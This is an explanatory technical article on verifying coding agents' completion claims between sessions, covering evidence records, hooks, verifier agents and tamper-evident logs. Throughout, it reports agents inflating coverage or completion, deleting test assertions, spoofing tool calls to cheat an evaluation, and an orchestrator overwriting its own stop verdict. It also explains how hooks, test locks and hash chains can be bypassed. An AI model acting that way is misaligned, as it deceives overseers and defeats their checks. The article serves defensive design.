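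ADLC's *Session Handoff Lessons Learned*, a practitioner's account of a cloud-operations project, describes an agent that claimed more than 90% test coverage (the share of the code that tests execute). The agent had based the figure on the number of test functions, none of which could run because of import errors. In another session, an agent reported a module as "100% complete" because its files existed, but the module failed to import. The project now requires each claim to include the path to the evidence, the exact command and the actual output.

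The exit code would have shown that the coverage claim was wrong, because pytest returns a non-zero code when it cannot load a test file. But pytest returns zero when it skips every test, so the test count still matters.

An agent can also make a test pass by weakening it. Agents in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, which was expected because the tasks asked for new tests. They also removed 101 assertion lines (the lines that compare actual with expected results) from existing tests. The removals are not proof of cheating, because the study found no added skip markers and no case where an agent's version of the tests passed while the original tests failed. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents were more likely than other contributors to change tests and add mocks. A test that replaces a payment service with a mock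 can pass even if the real service would reject the request. The successor should read the changes to a test along with its result.

Other evidence was true only when the agent collected it, or only for an earlier version of the code. One agent in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it covered an older commit, and the new build had not started. *AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents build other agents, found six unsupported final reports on newly created agents. In four of them, the coding agent vouched for code it had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its program worked on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. A commit hash does not reveal this if the agent tests uncommitted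 edits and then changes them again, so the agent also needs to record whether the working tree was clean.

### Why the harness should capture the output

If the agent types the record itself, the output field is only another claim. *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they’ve built* (Willison, 2026) presents Showboat, which addresses part of this problem by running a command for the agent and inserting both the command and its real output into a document. But Willison has seen agents edit the document directly, which can leave output in it that no command produced. According to the documentation on pkg.go.dev, Showboat can also rerun every command in a document and compare the results with the recorded output. This would expose invented output, but it takes up the time the record was meant to save, and it would also report harmless differences, such as a change in a test's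 running time.

Some agents have gone further than editing a demonstration and faked tool calls. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an AI evaluation group, into an incident in which agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an evaluation. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of spoofed tool calls.

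A harness can keep the record out of the agent's reach. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a separate collector that records tool calls and signs the evidence. The agent's tools cannot access the log store or the signing key. The collector records only the calls that pass through it. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for paying agents for completed work, grades evidence by its source and ranks the agent's own report lowest. In its worked example, the agent reports "no breaking changes", but a stored file comparison shows a new dependency that nobody approved. Jarmak similarly lets an agent's report move work only as far as "outcome ready" and requires independently observed evidence to complete it.

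Claude Code can capture such evidence with hooks, which are scripts or other handlers that it runs automatically at set points in a session. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes the `PostToolUse` event, which gives a hook the command and its result after a tool call succeeds. Failed calls trigger a separate event, `PostToolUseFailure`, so a hook attached only to `PostToolUse` would record only successful calls. Claude Code may also cut the middle out of a long error message, so a project that needs the complete output should have the harness save it separately.

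*Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harness that stores exit codes, times and file hashes for each attempt, and rejects an attempt if a required field is missing or does not match. These checks show which process ran, but not whether its answer was correct. If an agent writes a script that just prints "40 passed" and exits with zero, the harness will record that output accurately, so the successor needs the script as well as the result.

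### From instructions to mechanisms

The simplest way to enforce the rule is in the prompt. According to the training provider JR Academy, an agent in Anthropic's long-running harness may change only the `passes` field of an entry in the feature list. ZenML quotes the accompanying warning that "It is unacceptable to remove or edit tests". The list's JSON format makes overwriting less likely, but an agent can still edit the tests despite the format and the warning.

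A script can enforce the same restriction. Before each commit, it compares the old feature list with the new one and rejects any difference outside the `passes` fields. For each entry changed from false to true, it also requires an evidence record with an exit code of zero and the right code version.

ADLC uses a hook to block messages that contain words such as "done" or "finished" without a path to evidence in the `tmp/` folder. This makes a missing record obvious, but a path alone does not show that the file supports the claim. Many projects also exclude `tmp/` from git, so a successor working from a fresh copy would receive the claim without its evidence.

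Claude Code offers several levels of enforcement:

| Mechanism | What it does | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in `CLAUDE.md`, a file Claude reads at the start of every session | Tells the agent to run the tests and show the output | The agent may not follow it |
| `/goal` condition | Has a separate evaluator check a condition after every turn | Claude Code eventually ends a stalled run with the goal unmet |
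| `TaskCompleted` hook | Keeps a task open if a script exits with code 2 | Covers the built-in task list, not a project's own feature list |
| `Stop` hook | Makes the agent continue if a script fails | Claude Code can override it |

Claude Code prevents endless loops by ignoring the next block and ending the turn after Stop hooks have continued it eight times in a row. The count resets whenever Claude calls a tool, and users can raise the limit. Stop hooks also do not run when a user interrupts the agent, and an API error triggers a different event that cannot block anything. The next session therefore still needs the record, because a Stop hook does not guarantee that the previous session passed its final check.

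A Stop hook that always requires passing tests can work poorly for tasks that span sessions. An agent running out of context needs to be able to hand over an unfinished feature, and blocking it until the tests pass may lead it to weaken the tests. The hook can instead let the session end while the feature is marked as failing, and block only if the agent has marked it as passing without evidence.

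Test files need protection too. A course from Anthropic recommends that an agent fixing a bug first write a test that reproduces it, confirm that the test fails for the expected reason, and commit the test. A hook then blocks edits to test files while the agent repairs the code. When the test later passes, the result is stronger evidence because the test existed before the fix and the agent could not change it while making the repair.

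Such a lock is easy to leave incomplete. A hook that triggers only on Claude Code's `Edit` and `Write` tools does not run when a shell command rewrites the same file. Comparing the test files with the committed version just before the evidence run catches the change whichever tool made it. The agent may also be able to edit the hooks if they are in the project's settings file. Organisations can put them in managed settings instead, where a project's settings cannot turn them off.

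## Separate agents that verify inherited claims

A harness can save a test's real output, but someone still has to decide whether that output supports the claim. When the agent that did the work makes this decision, it tends to be too generous. Some harnesses therefore use a verifier agent with its own context, whose only job is to test another agent's claims. Anthropic's March 2026 harness is a well-documented example, and its verifier found many faults that the builder had missed. Verifiers that only read code have done much worse in 2026 measurements, typically accepting 40% to 66% of patches that fail their tests.

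### Why the worker should not judge its own work

Anthropic found that agents asked to evaluate their own output confidently praised it, even when a person could see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can determine whether the work is good, but agents also showed poor judgement on tasks with checkable results.

*Self Attribution Bias When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measures the effect in models judging whether code was correct. The score was the chance that a model would rate a random correct piece of code above a random incorrect one, so guessing would give 0.5. The score was 0.99 for code from elsewhere, but 0.89 when a model judged code it had just written. For most pairs of models, the bias was weaker when one judged the other's work.

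An evaluator with a fresh context has no history of writing the work, which removes some of its leniency but not all. Anthropic warns that a separate evaluator is still a language model and tends to be generous towards what language models produce. Anthropic separates the roles because it found that making a standalone evaluator sceptical was far easier than making a builder critical of its own work.

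A verifier with no feature to add can check inherited work more independently than the successor can. Although the successor did not write that work, its main task is to add the next feature, and acceptance bias makes it likely to build on whatever it finds.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Anthropic's harness used three agents to build whole applications from prompts of one to four sentences. The planner expanded the prompt into a product specification but left the technical details open, because a mistake there would have spread to everything built later. The generator wrote the application in sprints, one feature at a time, and the evaluator tested each sprint's result.

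Before a sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to test it. The evaluator objected to excessive scope, weak tests and missing edge cases, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on a contract. The generator started coding only after that. The contract for the level editor of a game-making program had 27 criteria. A saved contract would also be useful to a later session, because the agents agreed on its criteria before the code existed and so could not have tailored them to it.

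The evaluator then used the application through Playwright, a browser automation tool, and checked the interface, the server and the database. It graded product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below its threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received a detailed account of the faults. Averaging the grades could have let an attractive interface make up for a game that did not work.

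*Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, a set of third-party notes, reproduces two of the evaluator's bug reports. The first concerned a tool that was required to fill a rectangle with tiles when the user dragged the mouse. It placed tiles only at the start and end of the drag because the fill function was never triggered. The second concerned a requirement that users be able to reorder animation frames. The server's route for opening a frame by number was defined before its route for reordering frames, so the server tried to parse the word "reorder" as a frame number. Prabaker and Wilson report that unit tests did not catch a route-ordering bug of this kind.

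Anthropic gave the harness and a single agent the same prompt for a retro game maker, both using Opus 4.5. According to *Multi-Agent Harness*, a third-party page that reproduces the cost tables, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200. In the single agent's application, characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to input because the code connecting them to the running game was broken. The harness produced a playable game, although a character could overlap a platform and one level had a wall that the player could not jump past.

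The comparison used one run of each setup. The planner had also expanded the prompt into 16 features over ten sprints, so the evaluator accounts for only part of the improvement and part of the cost.

The evaluator's share is clearer in a later run, for which Anthropic switched to Opus 4.6, removed the sprints and had the evaluator check the whole application after each build. The task was to build a music production program that runs in the browser.

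| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First check | 8.8 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second check | 6.8 minutes | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 minutes | $5.88 |
| Third check | 9.6 minutes | $4.06 |

The three checks cost $10.39, about 8% of the $124.70 total. The two builds that acted on the evaluator's feedback cost $42.77, about four times as much as the checks.

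The first check found that users could not drag clips along the timeline, the instruments had no control panels, and the effects had no visual editors. The second found a record button that switched on and off without capturing any sound. An agent could easily have marked recording as finished because the button responded to clicks.

### The evaluator's weaknesses

Before tuning, the evaluator found real faults, then persuaded itself that they were unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Anthropic's engineers read its logs for judgements they disagreed with and revised its prompt, repeating this several times before its grading seemed reasonable. The tuned version still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features. A reviewer with a one-line prompt will probably perform more like the untuned version.

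Anthropic tested the evaluator only within builds, where the generator could still make repairs. It reports no test on work inherited from an earlier session. Inherited faults may also be harder to find than an unresponsive game, because many of the programs inherited in SWE-Residual failed only a few hidden tests.

### What to give the verifier

The verifier needs the user's original request, the running system and the completion claims, preferably in that order. It should draft its tests from the request before it sees any claims or code, so that the tests don't repeat the code's faults. A planner's specification cannot replace the request, because if the planner misread the request, the builder and the verifier would both work from the same mistake.

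The harness should start a running copy of the system from the recorded commit, with test accounts and its own database, so the verifier can delete records or try an invalid payment without doing any damage. The claims come last, with their evidence records.

The predecessor's reasoning should stay out of the verifier's context, at least at first. If that reasoning led to a wrong conclusion, a verifier that reads it may reach the same one. The evidence for this precaution is indirect and mixed. In the experiment by Ganz and colleagues, Opus did worse when it continued from Haiku's transcript, but it was not judging Haiku's work. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reports a randomised test in which judges of code patches accepted failed patches no more often when they also saw the agent's closing message. That message is much shorter than a transcript, so longer reasoning could still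 have an effect.

Withholding the transcript does little harm if the verifier gets the facts it needs, such as how to start the application and which tests are flaky. Once the verifier has recorded its verdict, it can open the transcript to look for the cause of a failure.

### Checking when a session ends or when the next begins

A verifier that runs at the end of a session can report faults while the agent that did the work still has it in context and can fix them with little extra work. However, a session that crashes or reaches its turn limit may end before the agent calls the verifier, and those sessions are the most likely to leave half-finished work. The harness can start the verifier itself to avoid this, but an end-of-session check still cannot detect later changes.

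Suppose a verifier approves 12 claims about a note-taking service on Friday evening. On Saturday, a colleague renames a column in the live database, and on Sunday the password for the email service expires. By Monday, the notes page fails to load and new users receive no confirmation email. All 12 approvals were correct on Friday, but only a check on Monday can find these faults.

A verifier that runs at the start of a session tests the system the successor will build on, which may be on a different machine from the one used in the previous session. It also delays the new work, and an agent that did not write the code has to make any repairs.

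Verification can be split between the end of one session and the start of the next. At the end, the verifier tests new claims thoroughly and saves the evidence. At the start, it retests the claims whose evidence has expired and tries the core path. If a project can run only one of these checks, the end-of-session check is better when a single agent works in an isolated environment, and the start-of-session check is better when several people or agents change the project or when it depends on outside services.

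### How many false claims get through

Suppose, for illustration, that a successor inherits 100 completion claims, 20 of which are false, and that the verifier rejects 70% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| False claims | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The verifier reduces the share of false claims from 20% to 7.7%, since six of the 78 accepted claims are false. Eight of the 22 rejections are mistaken. In general, if f is the share of claims that are false, d the share of false claims the verifier rejects, and a the share of true claims it rejects, then:

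false share of accepted claims = f(1 − d) ÷ [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)(1 − a)]

Rejections become less reliable as the predecessor makes fewer false claims. If 7% of the claims were false, as in the earlier estimate from Advani's data, the same verifier would reject about five false claims and nine true ones, so nearly two thirds of its rejections would be mistaken.

A mistaken rejection, like a false alarm from a flaky test, can lead the successor to repair code that works. The verifier's own set-up can cause such a rejection. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on regular work tasks from the research group Epoch AI. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was evaluating. A verifier that sets its timeout too short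 could similarly report a slow feature as broken.

Every rejection should therefore include steps that reproduce the failure, and the successor should run them before it changes any code. It could check the record-button report in a minute by pressing the button, playing a sound and looking for a recording.

### Verifiers that only read the code

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) divides verifiers of code changes into those that run the code and those that only read it. Reading takes fewer resources because it does not require a working environment, but a verifier that only reads can judge code by surface features such as style instead of by whether it works.

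Li measured how well models can judge a patch by reading it. Three models judged patches that 35 coding agents wrote for 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The models saw the repository's name, the issue and the patch, and could not run anything or open other files. The project's tests then determined whether each patch worked. The last two columns below apply each judge's error rates to the example of 20 false and 80 true claims.

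| Judge | Failed patches accepted | Working patches rejected | False claims accepted, of 20 | True claims rejected, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed verifier | 30% | 10% | 6 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% | 13 | 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% | 13 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% | 8 | 18 |

With GPT-5 mini as the verifier, the share of false claims would fall only from 20% to 16%. GPT-6 Sol would reduce it to about 11%, but most of the claims it rejected would be true. These figures could somewhat understate or overstate the verifiers' accuracy, because the tests sometimes misclassify a patch.

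The percentages are medians across the 35 agents, and the range was wide. GPT-6 Sol accepted 2% of one agent's failed patches and 69% of another's. On the same issues, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than from the weaker half. The pattern recurred with eight configurations of OpenHands, a different agent program. The judges also accepted failed patches more often on harder issues, meaning those that few other agents had solved.

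A project can't rely on its verifier's measured error rates after the builder changes. When Li corrected the judges' scores for a new agent version using their error rates on the previous version, the average error in the comparison between versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

Verifiers can still help choose among several attempts. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a model picked one of three patches for each issue, each from a different model. Random picks would have succeeded 76.1% of the time and perfect picks 84.4%. The verifier's picks succeeded 78.2% of the time, which is about a quarter of the possible gain over random picking. But a successor usually inherits only one version and has to decide whether to accept it.

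Giving a verifier more access to the project should help, but it still needs to run the code. *Dockerless* (2026) notes that a line of trained patch verifiers scores patches without using tools or inspecting the repository, and presents one that explores the repository before reaching a verdict. A verifier that explores can still end up guessing, as in *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), where an agent without access to an outside library's source code inferred what the library's functions did from their names. If the library is installed, the verifier can call the function and observe the result. Anthropic's evaluator found the reorder fault by using the application, though nobody has compared it with an otherwise identical evaluator that could only read.

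### What a second verifier adds

In the example, the first verifier accepted 78 claims, six of them false. Suppose a second verifier with the same error rates checks those 78. If its errors are independent of the first verifier's, it rejects 70% of the six false claims and leaves about two. If its errors are identical, it accepts all six.

Most real pairs fall somewhere between. If each verifier misses a share m of the false claims and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss a share of:

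m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With m = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, about four of the 20 false claims pass both checks. The second verifier also wrongly rejects some true claims, which would raise the number rejected from eight to about 15 if the two verifiers' errors were independent.

Shared errors are common among model judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which together gave about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula gives the same result:

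effective number of judges = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a worse case, in which nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Choosing a model from another company may not help much, since Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among the most accurate frontier judges, including those from different providers. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model, which is a different kind of judge. Verifiers of inherited code could be more or less correlated than the judges in these studies.

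Two verifiers that read the same patch can both overlook a function that nothing calls, so a second verifier is more useful if it collects different evidence. If the first operates the application through the browser, the second could write tests from the request or compare the database before and after each action. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies a similar idea to factual claims. When a panel of judges accepts a claim but the risk of a shared error is high, the system checks the claim against outside evidence. In a software project, the harness could require a payment on a test account before it accepts that payments work, however many verifiers agree.

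### Making one agent responsible for the whole

Adding verifiers can also lead each agent to leave problems for another to handle. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found this diffusion of responsibility in teams of Claude agents. One manager and eight coders built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program's safety score was the share of sepsis cases it caught. It was supposed to score at least 95% and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less, but no program could do both.

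Teams did worse on safety than a single agent with the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, but only one point for Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem when they noticed it. Many worked only on the module they were assigned.

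Srinivasan and colleagues then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team came from those three behaviours:

| Arrangement | Gain in safety score over the ordinary team | Gain left after accounting for testing, discovery and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
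| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. Most of its benefit came from more testing and repair. The manager's document of safety requirements seems instead to have made the coders more cautious within their own modules. Using both was the most reliable.

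Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and review by the manager. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

This evidence has limits for work that passes between sessions. The agents worked at the same time on separate modules, all the models were from Anthropic, and the task forced a choice between safety and cost. In a second task, a news recommender, the three behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model. But sessions that each build one feature divide the work in a similar way. A successor could easily assume that the verifier has checked the whole application when it has checked only the latest claims.

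The harness can prevent this by making one verifier responsible for whether the complete system meets the original request, and by holding back new features until the verifier gives a verdict. It is less clear whether the verifier should also make repairs. The safety lead could, which would save a handoff, but then nobody else would have checked the new code. If the verifier makes a repair, the harness should rerun the failed test and the tests for older features, and a different agent should review the change.

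## Append-only logs that record who wrote what and when

In an append-only log, sessions add entries at the end and never change or remove old ones. When a verifier finds that a completion claim was false, the correction is a new entry that points back to the mistake, so later sessions can trace the error. In a progress file that each session rewrites, the correction replaces the false claim, and later sessions cannot tell that anyone ever relied on it. Log entries can still be as wrong as any other notes, and an agent that can write to the file can usually rewrite it too.

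### The same false claim in a file and in a log

Suppose that in session 5 on the note-taking program, the agent wrongly reports that search now covers archived notes. In session 6, the agent relies on that report and builds a clean-up command that deletes every tag that search cannot find on any note. It runs the command on the user's notes and deletes 14 tags. In session 7, the agent searches for an archived note, finds nothing and repairs the search.

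If the agent in session 7 then updates a progress file, the file reads "Search covers archived notes: done. Tag clean-up: done." Both lines are now true, and the agent in session 8 has no reason to suspect that archived notes have lost their tags.

A log of the same work keeps the history:

| Entry | Session | Action and result |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 5 | Reported that search covers archived notes |
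| 42 | 6 | Built tag clean-up on top of search, ran it and deleted 14 tags |
| 43 | 7 | Searched for an archived note and found nothing; corrects entry 41 |
| 44 | 7 | Repaired search; the archived note now appears |

The agent in session 8 sees that entry 43 corrects entry 41, reads the log between them, and finds the clean-up. It can then look for the 14 tags in a backup. Rerunning the tests would not have revealed the loss, because both features now work.

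### What an entry contains

Entry 43 in full might look like this:

| Field | Content | Use to a later session |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Coding agent; the harness wrote the entry | Decide how far to trust it |
| Session | 7 | Find the rest of that session's work |
| Time | 24 November 2026, 09:12 UTC | Compare it with events outside the repository |
| Code version | Commit `b71e0d2` | Repeat the test on the same code |
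| Action | Searched for a word that occurs only in one archived note | See what the agent tried |
| Observed result | No notes found | Draw its own conclusion |
| Evidence | `evidence/search-43.txt` | Open the evidence record |
| Corrects | Entry 41 | Trace work built on the mistake |

The action and the result need separate fields because an agent can observe something correctly and misinterpret it. If an entry contained only "search is broken", an agent in a later session could not tell whether the earlier agent had searched for the wrong word.

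The author field should also distinguish a user's decision from an agent's idea. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a research log that tags each event as coming from the user, suggested by the AI, executed by the AI or revised by the user. A suggestion keeps its tag until the researcher explicitly confirms it. Without such a rule, "we could drop support for old files" might become "we are dropping support for old files" after two or three handoffs.

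Real logs often omit information that a successor needs to check an entry. *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes a design for recording the work of coding agents. Its sample log lines from one project give the time, action, task, agent and acceptance results such as "Rules documented: true". A successor can see which agent made that claim, but the lines include no code version or link to evidence, so the successor would have to repeat the check.

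### Computing the current status

At the start of a session, an agent mainly needs the current status of each feature, which it can get by reading the log in order and updating the status as it goes. In the example, search is broken after entry 43 and working after entry 44. The tag clean-up needs another check because entry 42 relied on a claim that a later entry corrected. A program can flag such entries for rechecking automatically if each entry also lists the earlier entries it depends on.

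In Dos Santos Filho's design, agents cannot write to the log, the status file or the project. An agent returns its proposed changes in a fixed format. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, checks them against the task's rules, appends a log entry, writes the files and recomputes the status file. A separate command can replay the whole log and compare a hash of the result with the stored one, which exposes any status edited by hand. A finished task never returns to "unfinished". If someone finds a defect, a new entry records it and opens a repair task.

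The design has had two trials. The first, a landing page, involved nine tasks and 49 log entries, with a combination of coding tools simulating the orchestrator. The second, a clinical dashboard, had 86 entries from four agents over about 15 hours. Neither trial had a rejected output. The replay check passed in both, which confirms that the status files matched the logs but does not measure the quality of the software. The dashboard log has 30 completion entries, although the paper counts 31 finished tasks.

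Giving an agent the old entries without computing their status can be worse than giving it nothing. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, simulated tasks in which the tool that worked would later stop working and another would take its place. They compared several kinds of memory after this reversal, over 50 random seeds:

| Memory | Success after the reversal |
|---|---|
| None | 30.9% |
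| All entries kept in use | 21.0% |
| Latest successful entry replaces the previous one | 21.0% |
| Contradicted entries archived and no longer used | 95.0% |

The third method failed because it recorded only successes. The old entry remained current until a new tool succeeded, however often the old tool failed. A project log has the same weakness if agents record finished features but not failed checks. Zhou and colleagues used fixed programs instead of language models. A language model might have identified an old entry as doubtful, so the size of the gap may differ for agents that use one.

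### Malformed entries

To compute the status, the program must also be able to read the entries. *Resume Means Resume* tested what happens when a framework saves a malformed checkpoint, a stored copy of a run's state. In one test program, the state was supposed to be a list of text strings, but a step added an empty value. LangGraph 1.2.9, a framework for agent workflows, saved the invalid list without an error on all three storage systems tested.

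When the last step produced the bad value, there was no error or warning, and a later read returned the corrupt state. When a step in the middle of a run produced it, an error appeared one step later, after the corrupt record had been stored. The framework could then no longer read that run's history.

The paper repeated the test in 40 live runs with two Claude models. In all 40, LangGraph silently saved the malformed checkpoint, and the failure appeared only at the next read, far from the write that caused it. The test software submitted the bad checkpoint itself, so the result shows how the framework handles such a record, not how often agents produce one.

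A late failure is hard for a resuming agent to diagnose because the session that wrote the bad record has ended. The paper's remedy is a gate that validates each checkpoint before saving it. When the gate rejected the invalid state, the last valid checkpoint remained readable. An append-only log needs the same gate even more, since malformed entries can't be edited later.

### Keeping the log short enough to read

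The 86 entries of the dashboard project take up about 15 kilobytes, or roughly 175 characters each. If the C compiler that Claude built over roughly 2,000 sessions had ten such entries per session, its log would have 3.5 million characters, or close to 900,000 tokens at four characters per token. Reading the log would nearly fill a million-token context window before the agent did any work, even though these entries are short and contain no test output.

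A session should start from a summary of the log, which might read: "This covers entries up to 44. Search works, including for archived notes. Tag clean-up needs a check because entry 42 relied on entry 41." The session can use the entry number to find where to continue reading if someone has added entries since. A program can produce the list of statuses. If a model writes the rest, the summary is a new claim that may leave things out, and the log remains the authority.

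*ESAA-Conversational* (2026) follows this division. Software captures the conversation automatically, compact views give each new agent the current state, and the agent can page through the full log when it needs more. The evidence comes from one workspace with 570 events. *Context as an Environment* (2026) has the agent search a single log that spans all its sessions. Large outputs go into separate files, and the log keeps a short preview of each and a pointer to its file. In Liu and colleagues' system, the agent ends each session by writing a brief record of what it did and which questions remain open, and in the next session it reads an index of these records.

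Old failures belong in the summary. On five open-ended research tasks, Liu and colleagues found that records of failed attempts sped up progress but could also keep a capable agent from going beyond what earlier runs had explored. An entry such as "caching did not help at commit `b71e0d2`" leaves more room for another attempt than "caching does not work".

### Nine features run from written logs

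*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) studies logs from actual use of a workflow in which Claude Code takes a project through fixed stages, and the user has to approve each stage before the next begins. An orchestrator agent assigns tasks and keeps an execution log. After each block of tasks, it compares the project's files with an earlier inventory and is supposed to stop if it finds a change that no task declared. The study covers nine features in seven projects, including software, books and the paper itself, with 288 finished tasks over 32 rounds of work.

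Interrupted work could be resumed. A book revision was done in eight rounds over fifteen days, and part of a video-analysis program in nine rounds over six days. In three projects, a session ran out of context, continued from an automatic summary, and then picked up the work from the task checkboxes, the log and the status fields.

One log, however, still had the status "in execution" when nothing was running. The workflow requires the next run to close such a round with the user, but a later session asked where the work had stopped and did not close it. Any status that a session has to clear itself has this weakness, because a session that crashes cannot write its last entry. A harness can avoid the problem by checking whether the session's process still exists and, if not, appending an entry that marks the session as interrupted. Dos Santos Filho's entry types include a timeout for this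 purpose, which closes an attempt without completing the task.

The orchestrator's own verdicts were less reliable. It flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks, but when Abdo and Brom read all the rows, they found more in checks it had recorded as clean. In one case, it logged that the round had to stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change that verdict to a pass. The original verdict survived only because the script targeted the wrong row. The round continued, and the next check followed four minutes later.

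Abdo and Brom designed the workflow, were its only users, and had no comparison group, so the study cannot show that the log made recovery easier than ordinary notes would have. The attempted rewrite, though a single case, is enough to show that an instruction not to change old entries does not protect them.

### Letting the harness do the writing

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) found that agents can often write the records they later rely on, and that resuming a session may load those records without checking them.

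Developers usually give the agent a tool for submitting entries but don't let it write to the log directly. The harness fills in the session, time, commit and command output, and the agent supplies only its interpretation. In *L3M* (2026), only one component of the harness may append to the log, and the harness uses the log to recompute what the model sees. In *Context as an Environment*, code written by the model can read the log but not change it. The delay from logging is negligible in *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025), which reports that its framework saves an event in under a millisecond and recovers from a crash in under 20 milliseconds.

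To protect the log from shell commands as well as editing tools, it has to be stored outside the agent's sandbox or belong to a different user account. On Linux, an administrator can also mark the file as append-only, which lets ordinary programs add to it but not overwrite it.

### Git history as a partial log

Many projects already have something close to an append-only log in git. Each commit records an author, a time and the previous commit, along with the message and the files. If every session commits its progress file, git preserves the versions that later sessions overwrote. In the search example, the agent in session 8 could find the false claim in the git history, but only if something prompted it to look.

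Git records changes to files, so it misses much of what a successor needs:

- It has no test results unless someone commits them or puts them in the message.
- It has no trace of an approach that the agent tried and discarded before committing.
- It does not record effects outside the files, such as the 14 deleted tags.
- The author's name comes from a setting that the agent can usually change.

Git also lets people and agents rewrite history. Amending replaces the latest commit, rebasing replaces a series of commits, and a squash merge combines a branch's commits into one. If a code host has a copy of the branch and refuses forced updates, a local rewrite will no longer match that copy.

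Git works well as a second record beside the log. Abdo and Brom used one project's Git history to establish that a suspicious change to a chapter came from their own commits. Agents can link the two records by putting the session and entry numbers in each commit message.

### Chaining entries with digests

Hash chaining makes changes to old entries visible. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls which tools agents may use, each log entry has a number, the previous entry's digest and its own digest. The hash function SHA-256 computes an entry's digest from the previous digest, the entry's number and its content, so changing any of these changes the digest.

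Here are three entries from the search example, with invented four-character digests in place of the real 64-character ones:

| Entry | Previous digest | Content | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | `c3d9` | Search covers archived notes | `a41f` |
| 42 | `a41f` | Tag clean-up deleted 14 tags | `7c02` |
| 43 | `7c02` | Archived note not found; corrects 41 | `e93b` |

If an agent changes entry 41 to "Search covers active notes only" to hide its mistake, the digest of the new text is `5d88`, which does not match the stored `a41f`. If the agent replaces the stored digest as well, the check fails at entry 42, which still contains `a41f` as the previous digest. Deleting entry 42 also breaks the chain, because entry 43 would then follow entry 41, whose digest does not match the previous digest stored in entry 43.

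An agent that controls the whole file can recompute every digest after its change and produce a valid chain. It can also delete entry 43, the correction. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a shortened log looks just like one that never had more entries.

To detect either change, someone has to keep the latest digest and the number of entries where the agent cannot reach them. If the harness has stored "43 entries, `e93b`" elsewhere, a log that ends at entry 42 or with a different digest fails the check. Computing the digests with a secret key the agent does not have would also expose a rewritten chain, but not a shortened one. Neither measure protects against tampering by whoever runs the harness. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log within the operator's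 own systems still requires trust in the operator.

A log that never deletes anything may preserve a password or a customer's address. *aiAuthZ* computes its digests from fingerprints of the sensitive content, so it can later erase the content and still verify the chain.

### Events that never reach the log

A chain protects only the entries in it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. If session 6 had deleted the tags without logging the deletion, every digest would still have matched.

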